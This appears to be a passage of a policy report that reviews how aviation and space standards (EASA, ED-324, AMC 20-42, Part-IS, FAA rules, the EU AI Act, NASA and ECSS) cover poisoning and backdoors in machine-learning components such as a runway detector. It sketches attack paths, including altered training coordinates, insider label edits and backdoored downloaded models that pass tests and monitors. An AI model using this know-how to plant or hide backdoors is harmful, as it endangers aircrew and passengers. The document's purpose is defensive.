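A developer who wants to reuse an existing model starts with an impact assessment under RU-01. EASA lists the points to consider, including the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance, documentation and licence. A model trained for daylight would fail this assessment if the new task included night flying. The list does not include who trained the model or who could have changed it.

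Under RU-03, the developer analyses the unused functions of an off-the-shelf model and deactivates them. If a model recognises aircraft, vehicles and runways, an engineer can use the documentation to identify the categories that aren't needed and switch them off. A backdoor is also an unused function, but the documentation does not list it, and it may not occupy a separate part of the network that can be deactivated.

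LM-02 also does not apply to off-the-shelf models, and for LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11 the developer may rely on the supplier's documentation if it is good enough. This is reasonable when the supplier is honest, because the developer cannot repeat training on data it does not have, but it lets a dishonest supplier replace most of the checks on training with its own account.

When a developer trains a published model further on runway pictures, all the learning objectives apply to the new training, and CM-01 calls for particular attention to the version and documentation of the starting model. This attention would stop somebody from swapping the starting model during the project, but it would not help against a backdoor already in the file when the developer downloaded it. Further training may not remove such a backdoor.

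### The limit on assurance levels and Proposed Issue 03

EASA's initial exclusion of items at level A or B applies to supervised learning, in which the examples have labels. EASA's reasons are the missing methods of compliance and the lack of operational experience with the guidance. Items that use unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, may be no higher than level D, because its generalisation bounds are even less mature. Developers also may not reduce the level of an item inside an ML constituent.

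The limit was set because methods are immature, not to counter attackers, but it also restricts what an attacker can achieve. A backdoor in a level C component should not be able to destroy the aircraft by itself if the safety assessment correctly judged the component's worst failure.

A developer who cannot meet every learning objective may add protection in flight, such as a monitor that watches the output and switches to a conventional backup. Such protection could limit the effect of a backdoor, but EASA does not accept it as a substitute for work on information security.

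EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and described it as the last concept paper under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be at a distance or not involved.

These additions create new opportunities for tampering. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from a simulator and a reward (a score for each action), so an attacker could alter either one without leaving a false label. Advanced automation removes the safeguard of a pilot who can see the runway and may notice that the box on the display is in the wrong place.

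*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the W-shaped process remains and that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality. It also describes a new idea called net safety benefit, under which an EASA board could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 allows no reduction. The change may be sensible for preventing accidents, since strict requirements can keep a useful warning system out of service. Its drawback for tampering is that developers would demonstrate the benefit in ordinary operation, where a backdoor is inactive, and a good result would then reduce the scrutiny the system receives.

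### ED-324/ARP6983

EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the missing detail. A joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019 is developing the main one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA technical meeting that August, describes the seventh draft. The new standard fills a gap between ARP4754, which covers whole aircraft systems, and the standards for individual items, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Requirements pass from the system to the ML constituent, the new standard governs the learning, and the established standards govern the resulting software and hardware.

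The first issue applies only to airborne and air traffic systems that use supervised learning and do not learn in service. For aircraft, it covers levels up to C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. The presentation lists information security as out of scope.

The draft's scope therefore does not cover training-time attacks, and neither does its approach to safety. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a systematic process for limiting development errors and unintended behaviour. They add that a deployed model is ordinary software, either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, where correct means that it meets its requirements. A detector with a backdoor can meet every written and tested requirement, so it would count as correct.

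The Aerospace Industries Association asked in February 2024 for the first issue of the standard to deal with attacks. The committee kept security out of the standard but approved a security subgroup, SG9, in July 2025. A month later, the subgroup was still writing its charter. It planned to look for gaps in existing security guidance and to consult EASA, the FAA and other standards committees.

| Date | Step |
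|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | First SAE ballot ends, with about 1,800 comments to resolve |
| July 2025 | Committee approves the information security subgroup |
| 1 August 2025 | EUROCAE opens a 45-day public consultation |
| March 2026 | Planned date of the second SAE ballot |
| June 2026 | Original target for publication |
| 31 December 2026 | Current target for ED-324 and for the separate report on information security |
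| 30 June 2027 | Target for supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning |

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from both members and non-members. In its annual report for 2025, EUROCAE (2026) lists the standard among the highlights of almost 150 in development. EUROCAE has since moved the target for the standard from June to the end of 2026, and its working group's page lists both ED-324 and the security report as drafts. The security report's title describes it as an "assessment of information security concerns", which suggests that it will analyse the problem rather than set objectives that a regulator could hold a developer to.

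### Rules in preparation

EASA's formal rulemaking began with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to its full title, given in the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the package contains detailed specifications, means of compliance and guidance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology. If so, individual settings such as a learning rate are more likely to appear in the supporting guidance than in the specifications.

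According to EASA, the proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 in that section calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. The Act largely leaves aviation rules to apply these requirements to aircraft, so a manufacturer's duties depend on which of them EASA includes in those rules.

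According to the minutes of a December 2025 standards meeting, the proposal does not cover cybersecurity. If so, it would not apply the part of the Act that mentions poisoning to aircraft, and existing aviation security rules would have to address such attacks. However, the minutes are a second-hand account of a draft that EASA can still change.

EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to each field of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent work on AI included the first proposal and Proposed Issue 03 but not the second proposal.

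The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, but the agency has published no comparable set of objectives. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It favours gradual introduction and industry consensus standards. American coverage of the training process may therefore depend heavily on ARP6983, which excludes security.

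### Security in separate standards

The committee had defensible reasons for leaving security out. Safety and security specialists have different skills, and aviation already has security standards and regulators who know how to apply them. SAE International and EUROCAE present it as an advantage that the new standard leaves the existing ones unchanged. The committee also had 1,800 comments to answer, and adding a subject on which experts disagree would have taken even longer. EASA says that no protective measures for machine learning have proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of such a system may degrade faster than that of conventional aviation technology. A separate security document is easier to revise when a new attack appears.

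A company also usually uses the same training servers for several projects, so it makes more sense to protect them under one security programme than to justify their security separately for each component.

The arrangement works only if the security side takes responsibility for the training environment and knows what to protect there. For example, the maker of a runway detector might rent training computers from a cloud provider. The safety engineers check the data for errors and assume the training log is genuine. The aircraft security engineers examine the aircraft's networks and how software is loaded. The company's IT department guards the servers against intruders, but it does not know that the approved learning rate is 0.001 or which version of the starting weights the project should use. An employee with a valid password can change either one, and each group can reasonably believe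 that preventing this is someone else's job.

Linking the documents would help more than merging them. ED-324 could leave the choice of security measures to other standards and still require evidence that they were in place, such as a record of everyone who could write to the data, settings and weights, with hashes of the files at each approved step. EASA's note under DA-04 is a modest example of such a link, because a safety engineer can learn from it that somebody has to consider poisoning and where to look. The note applies only to data sets. A similar note under LM-02 would cover hyperparameters and starting weights, and one under LM-03 would cover the training software.

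## Aviation cybersecurity rules and the training environment

ED-324 will leave security to other standards, so protection against a poisoned data set depends on aviation's existing cybersecurity rules. Some of these rules cover the aircraft, and others cover the companies that design, build and operate it. The aircraft rules are more detailed, but a training server is not part of an aircraft, so the company rules, which began to apply in Europe in October 2025, are more likely to cover it.

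### How engineers secure an aircraft

Airworthiness security means protecting an aircraft's safety from hacking. RTCA, the US standards body that publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly issue the main documents. DO-326 (ED-202 in Europe) sets out the process a manufacturer follows, and DO-356 (ED-203) describes methods for carrying it out. The current methods document, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), explains why the process is separate: "Existing safety processes have not had to consider intentional disruption."

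In Europe the underlying requirement is CS 25.1319, which EASA added to its specifications for large aeroplanes in 2020. DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems* reproduces the text. A manufacturer must protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could harm safety, and must show that it has identified, assessed and, where necessary, reduced the risks.

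EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes an accepted way of doing this. It is not mandatory, but a manufacturer who prefers another way needs EASA's agreement. The manufacturer carries out a risk assessment in six steps:

1. Define the security environment, including any assumptions about outside organisations and processes.
2. List the assets.
3. Find the paths an attacker could take to them.
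4. Work out what a successful attack would do to safety.
5. Judge how serious the threat is, given the protection already in place.
6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, add protection, check that it works and assess the risk again.

AMC 20-42 assesses risk by combining the severity of an attack's consequences with the difficulty of carrying it out. Difficulty replaces the probability per flight hour that safety engineers use, so nobody has to estimate how often a person will decide to commit sabotage. The acceptable level of risk depends on the aircraft. EASA may reject a threat with a potentially major effect on a large aeroplane but accept the same threat on a large helicopter.

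Engineers verify the protection through analysis, robustness tests, inspections and reviews. Where necessary, they also test it as an adversary would, which DO-178C does not call for. After approval, AMC 20-42 calls for the manufacturer to make a new assessment when an unforeseen threat appears. A newly published method of planting backdoors could be such a threat to a detector already in service.

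The documents are being updated. RTCA and EUROCAE have issued a newer edition of the process, DO-326B/ED-202B, and in September 2025 EASA was revising AMC 20-42 to recognise it, according to meeting minutes (RTCA, 2025). *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) still listed the older ED-202A as the recognised edition in July 2026. The committee has also begun work on DO-356B/ED-203B, which was on the agenda for a June meeting (RTCA, 2026).

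### Intentional unauthorised electronic interaction

Whether these rules cover a poisoned data set depends first on the meaning of "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". RTCA defines it as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because someone acts without authorisation on "information and/or aircraft system interfaces", for example by accessing, changing, blocking or destroying them. The definition includes the consequences of malware and "forged data" but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance.

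Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer's server and changes the runway coordinates that a script uses to calculate the labels. On a plain reading of the definition, this is an unauthorised interaction. The intruder acts deliberately and without permission, and the change could affect the aircraft because the detector will learn to put the runway in the wrong place. The coordinates are information, and the definition does not require the information to be on board or the harm to be immediate. Some other training-time attacks are harder to classify.

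| Event | What was unauthorised | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder moves runway coordinates on the developer's server | Both the access and the change | Yes |
| An employee with a valid password enters false labels | The change, but not the access | Probably |
| A supplier delivers images that contain a planted trigger | Nothing on the developer's own systems | Perhaps, as forged data |
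| A stranger publishes a model with a backdoor, and the developer downloads it | Nothing, since the stranger owns the file | Perhaps, as forged data or malware |
| An engineer mistypes the learning rate | Nothing, and it was not deliberate | No |

The answers also depend on which wording applies. An older version of the definition, which GlobalSpec reproduces from ED-202, covers "electronic information" and malware but does not mention forged data. EASA's summary of its 2020 decision describes the threat as interaction with the aircraft's "on-board electronic networks and systems", which would exclude a training server. EASA's later concept paper on machine learning refers to systems "on the ground and on board of the aircraft", which could include one.

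Even if the definition fits, CS 25.1319 only requires the manufacturer to protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the label server is none of these. However, the requirement applies to aeroplane systems "considered separately and in relation to other systems". The FAA uses the same phrase in its proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), and explains that it reflects concern about threats spreading between systems. A backdoor spreads this way from the training server to the aircraft, although it takes months and travels inside an approved file.

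The FAA's list of sources of vulnerability includes maintenance laptops, airport networks, USB devices, satellite links and software that technicians load in the field, but not the computers on which a manufacturer develops that software. This suggests that regulators were thinking of routes other than the development environment. The aircraft rules therefore cover training-time attacks only by implication, if at all.

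### A risk assessment for the runway detector

The six steps of AMC 20-42 would work for a training-time attack if the security team chose to include one. The table applies them to two ways of making the runway detector misplace its box.

| Step | Attack through software loading | Attack through training data |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The airline's technicians and their laptops | The developer's staff, servers and image suppliers |
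| Asset | The approved detector file | The runway coordinates, images and unfrozen weights |
| Attack path | A thief uses a stolen laptop to load an altered file | An intruder moves a runway's corners before training |
| Safety consequence | The display misleads the crew | The display misleads the crew |
| Protection | The aircraft rejects files without a valid signature | The developer compares the coordinates with an independent survey |
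| Verification | Testers try to load an unsigned file | Testers move a corner and see whether anyone notices |

A team that considered only the loading path could do excellent work and still overestimate the aircraft's security. An attacker will normally choose the easiest path, so if D_load and D_train are the difficulties of the two attacks, the difficulty that matters is

D = min(D_load, D_train)

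Suppose the team rates difficulty from 0 to 10, with loading an altered file scoring 9 and changing a coordinate scoring 3. The correct overall score is 3, but the team will report 9 if it leaves out the training path.

The omission would probably happen in the first step, when the team writes down its assumptions. A harmless-looking assumption such as "the development network is secure" removes the whole right-hand column. It may be true, but somebody has to check it. RTCA says that DO-356A gives no guidance on how a company should divide certification responsibilities, so the document contains no instruction for aircraft security engineers to ask the IT department whether the network is secure.

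### EASA's security objectives for machine learning

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* contains the objectives for learning assurance. It also adapts AMC 20-42 to machine learning and adds three objectives for the product.

| Objective | What the developer does | EASA's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| IS-01 | Identifies security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system "and its data sets" | Consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks |
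| IS-02 | Documents how it will reduce those risks | Use controls specific to machine learning from a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| IS-03 | Verifies that the controls work | For example, use the STRIP method to check for poisoning before the model enters service |

IS-01 settles much of the uncertainty in the aircraft rules by including the data sets in the assessment, so a developer cannot simply assume they are trustworthy. EASA describes poisoning as altering data to change the algorithm's behaviour in a way the attacker has chosen, which fits both targeted poisoning and backdoors. In an oracle attack, someone sends a model chosen inputs and studies the outputs. This does no damage by itself, but EASA warns that it can help an attacker prepare a poisoning attack, for instance by helping them build a stand-in model.

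EASA's suggestions are looser than its objectives, since it writes that a developer "could" consider poisoning. The 2021 ENISA report also predates several attacks on the training process, including the 2023 attack on dropout and the malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime. A developer who relied only on the report's list might not examine the training software for either attack. The objective itself is broader and covers the specific threats that machine learning introduces.

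Because protection may weaken as new attacks appear, EASA wants these systems to fail "safely and securely" under attacks nobody foresaw. A runway detector could fail safely by removing its box from the display when something goes wrong. A backdoor makes this difficult because a compromised detector draws a normal-looking box in the wrong place and gives no sign of failure.

A separate chapter deals with organisations. Its provision ORG-02, on the continuous assessment of security risks, contains the advice on poisoned data sets that EASA's note under DA-04 refers to. ORG-05 adds a way for suppliers, workers and others to report possible vulnerabilities, and ORG-06 requires that the approving authorities be able to audit the system. The reporting channel may be more useful against an insider than most technical checks, since a colleague might notice somebody editing labels without a reason.

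None of these provisions is binding by itself. EASA can cite them in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular project will handle a difficult question, and the applicant then has to respond. Without such an item, a developer can treat the provisions as advice.

### Part-IS and the training cluster

Part-IS, by contrast, is binding and consists of two regulations. According to EASA, Regulation 2022/1645 applies from 16 October 2025 to organisations that design and produce aircraft, and Regulation 2023/203 applies from 22 February 2026 to most other aviation organisations and the authorities. Each organisation must run an information security management system, a permanent set of procedures for finding security risks to aviation safety, reducing them and responding to incidents.

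EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), the guidance for design and production organisations, includes in the scope of Part-IS all roles, processes and information systems that may cause or contribute to consequences for aviation safety. Neither the definition of an unauthorised interaction nor the boundary of the aircraft determines this scope. Working out whether it includes a training cluster (the computers used to train the model) takes a few steps of reasoning.

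Part-IS can apply directly to a training environment only if it covers the company that runs it. It covers approved aircraft designers, so it can also cover their own training clusters. A start-up that sells a designer a finished detector may have no aviation approval, in which case Part-IS applies to it only through the designer.

For the rules to cover the training cluster, a security breach there must also be able to affect safety. An intruder could plant a backdoor in a level C runway detector that misleads the crew during an approach. The company cannot rely on testing to remove this risk, because its test images do not contain the trigger.

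The training process, the cluster, the jobs of the people who label images, and the data are all in scope if a breach can affect safety. EASA says the management system is meant to protect an organisation's information assets, and it expects the company to choose controls for every layer, including data. Images, labels, settings and starting weights are all information on which the product's safety depends.

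Part-IS covers training-time attacks by implication, and the implication is strong on EASA's reading. EASA wrote in its concept paper that compliance with the two Part-IS regulations will require organisations to manage security during design, production and operation, and gave "data poisoning in development" as an example. The concept paper is not law, but EASA's reading matters in practice because it approves design organisations.

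The guidance also describes how safety and security engineers, who work separately, should exchange information. Safety engineers supply the system's architecture, the known hazards and the maximum acceptable likelihood of a successful attack, which depends on the severity of the consequences. Security engineers reply with additional threats, possible new hazards and the likelihood they have achieved, along with its uncertainty. The exchange continues until the risk is acceptable. For the runway detector, the safety team might report that a displaced box is a major failure, and the security team might reply that anyone with write access to the coordinate database could cause one.

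When a risk is unacceptable, the company has to treat it. Under EASA's guidance, the measures should cover the whole life of each asset, including configuration management, the supply chain and contracted services. For a rented training cluster, this would include the cloud provider. If the company delays a measure, it should record the reason, and the head of the design organisation or a delegate has to accept the delay.

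Part-IS leaves the choice of measures to the company, so it does not itself require a developer to record a fingerprint of every data set, have a second person approve a new learning rate or keep the logs of the final training run. A company could satisfy an inspector with strong passwords, network monitoring and staff training. These would help against an intruder but do little against an employee who is allowed to edit the labels. Whether the company's measures protect against poisoning depends on whether its risk assessors know how poisoning works.

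Part-IS also has limited coverage of material from outside a company. A company has to identify its interfaces with other organisations that could expose it to risk, so it should examine a supplier that labels data under contract. Its duties are less clear for a model downloaded from a public website, with no contract and perhaps no identifiable supplier.

A company that believes it poses no security risk to aviation safety may apply for an exemption, known as a derogation, from most of these duties. It must document why no such risk exists, and the authority checks whether its inventory of digital systems, data flows and processes is complete. A firm that trains runway detectors would have trouble showing that it poses no such risk. EASA also allows the effort to vary with a company's complexity and its importance to the safety of others, so a small firm doesn't need the same procedures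 as an aircraft manufacturer.

Inspectors have had little time to apply these rules to machine learning. In December 2025, after the rules had begun to apply to designers, a European task force was still testing the method for assessing risks, according to minutes from RTCA (2025). At the same meeting, the committee that writes supporting guidance for these management systems noted that many topics remained open. It is therefore uncertain how strictly an authority will examine a training cluster.

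### The proposed rule in the United States

The FAA has regulated aircraft cybersecurity since 2009 through special conditions for designs with novel or unusual features, beginning with the Boeing 787. The conditions have generally required an applicant to do three things:

- isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access or protect them against it;
- prevent inadvertent and malicious changes to the systems needed for safe operation;
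- establish procedures that keep the protection working in service.

The FAA issued 68 sets of these conditions from 2013 to 2022 and estimated that each took about 170 hours of staff time. In August 2024 it proposed to replace most of them with a permanent rule, section 25.1319, which resembles the European requirement with the same number. An applicant would have to identify and assess the security risks from "all intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", reduce them as necessary and provide instructions for maintaining the protection. The proposal also covers engines and propellers, but it adds no rule for small aeroplanes or helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient. It would therefore not apply to a runway detector built for general aviation.

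The rule is late. In September 2025 the FAA expected to issue it in March 2026, and in December it was still aiming for the end of that month. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent the final text to the White House budget office for approval. In July, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, still described the rule as a proposal.

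The FAA continues to issue special conditions. In June 2026 it published one for a Honeywell modification of the Boeing 757-200. The condition concerns a digital architecture that gives outside networks more access to previously isolated systems (ARSA, 2026). The FAA usually issues cybersecurity special conditions because of new connections like these. A runway detector that receives pictures from a fixed camera might add no outside connection, so the FAA might see no need for a special condition, even if the detector's training data passed through a dozen companies. The agency could instead treat the learned component itself as the novel feature and write a condition that mentions training data.

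During certification, as GAO describes it, the applicant submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers examine the aircraft's architecture, and tests show whether the protections work on a prototype. The applicant must reduce the risks to the FAA's satisfaction. The procedure starts from the aircraft's architecture, which does not include the training server, though an FAA engineer could still ask about it.

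The FAA says that under the proposed rule, an applicant may reduce risks through "process controls" as well as technical protection on the aircraft. A record of who changed the training data could be such a control. An applicant could therefore count good practice in the training environment towards compliance, but the rule would not require it.

Other American rules do not clearly cover the training environment. In March 2023 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) imposed cybersecurity measures on certain airports and aircraft operators, but not on developers of aircraft software. The TSA later clarified that the measures exclude anything inside or outside an aircraft that contributes to its airworthiness, which might well include a training cluster. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 then gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft.

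The same law requires the FAA to establish regular screening of software-based systems for signs of compromise. Such screening could find a file altered after approval, but comparing the file with its approved version would not reveal a backdoor introduced during training, because the approved version would contain it too.

None of these American aviation rules explicitly requires the developer of an aircraft component to secure its own training network. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* describes an FAA proposal that would require service providers in the drone sector to protect their networks from unauthorised access and limit each employee's access to what the job requires. They could show compliance by following ISO 27001, the general international standard for information security management. EASA's guidance maps the tasks in Part-IS to the same standard, so a comparable American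 rule for aircraft designers could build on existing work.

A new committee may propose a rule that covers the training environment. A 2024 law directed the FAA to convene experts to review cybersecurity standards for civil aircraft, airports, air traffic control and aeronautical products. According to RTCA, the committee has six working groups and must deliver its recommendations in December 2026. One group covers security in design and production, and another considers emerging technology. These two groups could address the training of flight software, but their titles don't make clear whether they will.

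Recommendations can take years to become rules. The wording behind section 25.1319 comes from an earlier committee, whose working group submitted its report in August 2016, and nearly ten years later the FAA had still not finished the rule. Special conditions for individual projects are quicker, and any new American requirement on training data would probably appear there first.

The main threat to aircraft has so far justified the FAA's priorities. GAO knows of no report of a successful cyberattack on avionics, an aircraft's electronic systems. However, it lists insecure supply chains among the weaknesses that aviation incidents have exposed, and training data is part of a supply chain.

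### The EU's AI Act and the draft standard on AI cybersecurity

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect attacks on training data and pre-trained components, and to deal with their effects. An employee is not obviously a third party, so Article 15 may be weaker against insiders than against intruders.

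Aircraft manufacturers do not have to follow Article 15 of the EU AI Act directly. As adopted in 2024, the Act groups civil aviation with other sectors that already have detailed safety laws, and Article 2 exempts products in that group from most of the Act. Article 108 amends the main EU aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. This gives the Commission more freedom than if it had to apply the requirements, and manufacturers' obligations begin only when the resulting aviation rule takes effect.

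EASA's first AI rulemaking proposal leaves out cybersecurity. At the December 2025 meeting, however, RTCA recorded that EASA was considering how to adapt its security provisions to machine learning, specifically through activities on the data sets developers use. This would be the most direct way to apply Article 15 to a runway detector's training images. The existing objectives IS-01 to IS-03 were not written to implement the final Act, since the concept paper refers only to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

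The draft standard prEN 18282 supports the Act with more detail and names both data poisoning and model poisoning. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. This presumption has little value for an aircraft manufacturer, because Article 15 does not apply to its product. The standard could still influence aviation, since EASA says it follows the work of the European committee on AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. A company could also use the draft's list of attacks in its Part-IS risk assessment, so that the assessment lists poisoned training data by name.

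## Spacecraft software standards

Spacecraft developers must meet the standards set in their customers' contracts rather than those of an airworthiness regulator. In civil spaceflight the customer is often NASA or the European Space Agency (ESA), which use different families of standards. Both families now include advice on machine learning that mentions poisoning, but the advice is binding only if a project adopts it.

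### NASA's requirements and its advice on AI

NASA's main software rules are in NPR 7150.2, a directive on how the agency acquires, develops and maintains software. NASA issued the current version, *NPR 7150.2D*, in March 2022. The agency's own projects must follow it, but outsiders must do so only where a law or contract requires it (NASA, 2022). A contract to build a probe for NASA will normally include that requirement, but a company that launches its own satellites does not have to follow the directive.

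The directive sets minimum requirements. NASA's centres, programmes and projects can add their own, as Tashakkor (2024) explains in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*. A single mission could therefore require protection for its training environment.

The software's class, from A to F, determines how much of the directive applies. NASA notes that one project often contains software of several classes. Flight software for space missions belongs in the top classes, while class E covers research and general-purpose software. A team might put its training program in class E because the program runs only on the ground, even though it produces the weights of a class B component. The program would then be subject to fewer requirements than the software whose behaviour it determines.

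A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance and software safety. NASA (2026) combines it with the directive in an electronic handbook, which adds explanations and guidance. The handbook's advice on learned components is in NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*. A machine learning component must still satisfy all the directive's requirements, including those on cybersecurity and configuration management. The directive therefore implicitly covers training-time attacks, since a project that must evaluate its security risks can hardly leave out the training data.

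The handbook lists model poisoning and compromised weights among the threats. NASA says projects should verify where models and components came from, sign the files cryptographically, audit the software they depend on and plan how to respond if a component turns out to be compromised. They should also keep versions of every AI artefact, be able to recreate a model and track hyperparameters from one experiment to the next, which would leave a record of a changed learning rate. EASA's suggested method for configuration management does not name hyperparameters.

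Most of this advice is worded as "should", but a summary for managers says that projects must archive, version, validate and document their data sets and weights, and it cites numbered requirements for this. It also tells managers to treat training data as safety-critical when the system that uses it is critical. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026), a short article, likewise ranks training data quality among the most critical factors. However, clean-label attacks show that good-quality data can still have been tampered with.

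Because ordinary code coverage does not work for neural networks, NASA advises developers to show that each component of the network affects the output. This could expose the toy backdoor in which one unit stays at zero until a trigger appears. Engineers could remove that unit without changing any result on the test images, so they would have to explain what it was for. But a trained backdoor may not have its own unit, and large networks tend to contain harmless units that rarely affect the output.

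NASA recommends limiting AI to uses that are not safety-critical unless the responsible authority approves a safety case, a documented argument about the hazards and how the project controls them. NASA's examples of hazards are hallucinations (false statements by a model), unsafe use of tools and failures caused by changing data. They do not include planted backdoors, so a team that used them as a checklist could overlook backdoors in its safety case, even though NASA's security advice mentions poisoning.

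### Europe's standards and the machine-learning handbook

ESA, national agencies and industry associations in Europe jointly write the ECSS standards. ECSS-E-ST-40 covers software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 covers software product assurance. A customer makes them binding by putting them in the contract, usually after tailoring them (removing or changing requirements that do not suit the project).

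ECSS's *Machine learning handbook*, first issued in November 2024, is advisory. It applies to software in criticality categories B to D but not category A, which covers life-critical functions. ECSS admits that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control programs, not learning systems. ECSS-Q-ST-80 lists ten characteristics of good software, including security but not the quality of training data.

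Space agencies have no finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own. Some companies have started writing internal standards. When ECSS prepared the handbook, the rocket maker Ariane Group was writing rules for building and certifying learned algorithms. The data quality measures in these rules were already fairly detailed, but the part on certification still needed work.

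ECSS advises projects to apply the ordinary software standards as far as they can and to drop activities for which the necessary material does not exist. This is sensible, since nobody can usefully read millions of weights. But reviews also hinder dishonest programmers, and a project that drops a review may not replace it with anything that would stop someone from tampering with the weights.

The handbook mentions poisoning in a passage on adversarial testing, alongside deceptive inputs and attempts to copy a model. But the test it describes feeds altered inputs to the finished model, and most of the remedies also concern inputs. A project could run the test and apply all the remedies without ever examining its training data for tampering.

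The general advice on data is more useful. Developers should know the origin of their data and every operation applied to it, and have a mechanism to prevent corruption during storage and processing. They should also store the training, validation and test sets and record the exact version of the training software. An investigator could use these records to trace a poisoned image to its source, unless the attacker could edit them too.

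For categories B and C, ECSS advises developers to consider whether they need to qualify the inference engine, the program that runs the finished model. It gives no such advice for the software that trains the model, so a project could qualify the inference engine without examining the training software. For aircraft, EASA's objective LM-03 does address whether to qualify the training software.

Spacecraft developers also depend heavily on simulation, because real data may not exist before launch or may be too sensitive to share. Some simulators run the actual flight software on an emulated processor and simulate the satellite's equipment, the forces on it and the positions of the Sun and Moon. Testing would miss a slight change to the simulated camera for the same reason it would miss a consistent shift in the runway coordinates. ECSS suggests calibrating simulators against real measurements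 where they exist, and this comparison could also reveal such a change.

In the handbook, ECSS welcomes the many free models that space projects can reuse, but warns that further training of an existing model can leave behind functions that the mission does not need. One of its remedies is to avoid existing models altogether, which would also keep out any backdoors in them. Another is a "safety cage", separate software that monitors the model and keeps the system out of dangerous states. A safety cage can limit the damage from a backdoor even if no one knows it exists, but an attacker can still cause errors that the cage classifies as safe.

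ECSS expected the aviation standard for machine learning, now called ED-324, to appear in 2023 and thought that space projects could adapt much of it. Because ED-324 excludes information security, a space project that adopted it would need another source of security requirements.

### SPARTA and NIST's guide for satellite operators

The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA* (2025) describes its catalogue of attacks on spacecraft as a public resource for the developers, owners and operators of space systems. Using it is voluntary, but a customer can copy its countermeasures into a contract. Version 3.2 appeared in March 2026 and, according to New Space Economy's *SPARTA Countermeasures* (2026), ranks 90 countermeasures in three tiers by effectiveness, feasibility and cost.

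Thummala and colleagues, who ran the learning-rate experiment, criticised SPARTA in 2024 for treating attacks on machine learning only as a way to avoid detection, for instance by poisoning a security monitor so that it ignores an intruder. The criticism was partly mistaken, because they cited SPARTA's entry on that technique but overlooked a general entry on poisoned training data that the Aerospace Corporation had published in October 2022. That entry already described an attacker who adds examples with a trigger to gain a backdoor into the model.

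The Aerospace Corporation (2022) last revised the general entry in March 2026, and the current text also describes triggers in images, telemetry or radio signals that make a model fail at a time and place the attacker chooses. In its revised entry on evasion, The Aerospace Corporation also mentions biased sampling, in which the attacker leaves out rare but critical examples. This attack adds nothing false to the data, so a reviewer who checks each remaining example will find nothing wrong.

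Thummala and colleagues also objected that SPARTA does not separate training on the ground from training on board, and this criticism still holds. The main countermeasure against poisoning, the Aerospace Corporation's *Machine Learning Data Integrity* (2022), already applied to the spacecraft, the ground segment and the development environment before they wrote. The corporation's *SPARTA Countermeasures* defines the ground segment as the facilities that operate the spacecraft, and the development environment as the factories and organisations that build the spacecraft and its software. An engineer can infer that training data needs protection in all three places, but the entries on poisoning do not explain how the risks differ between them.

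They also called the recommended countermeasures generic, with some reason. For example, the 2022 entry recommends backups, but a backup of poisoned data is also poisoned. Its advice on data integrity is more specific. Developers should look for bad examples before training, by hand and with statistical checks, because a poisoned model is very difficult to repair. But a small amount of poisoned data can pass a statistical check, as the calculation for the runway images showed.

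NIST's report IR 8270, published in July 2023, offers commercial satellite operators voluntary, introductory guidance on cybersecurity. According to Thummala and colleagues, it does not identify attacks on machine learning as a threat to spacecraft. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning covers data poisoning, but it is about AI in general, so a satellite operator would have to know about the threat already to look for it there.

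### Training after launch

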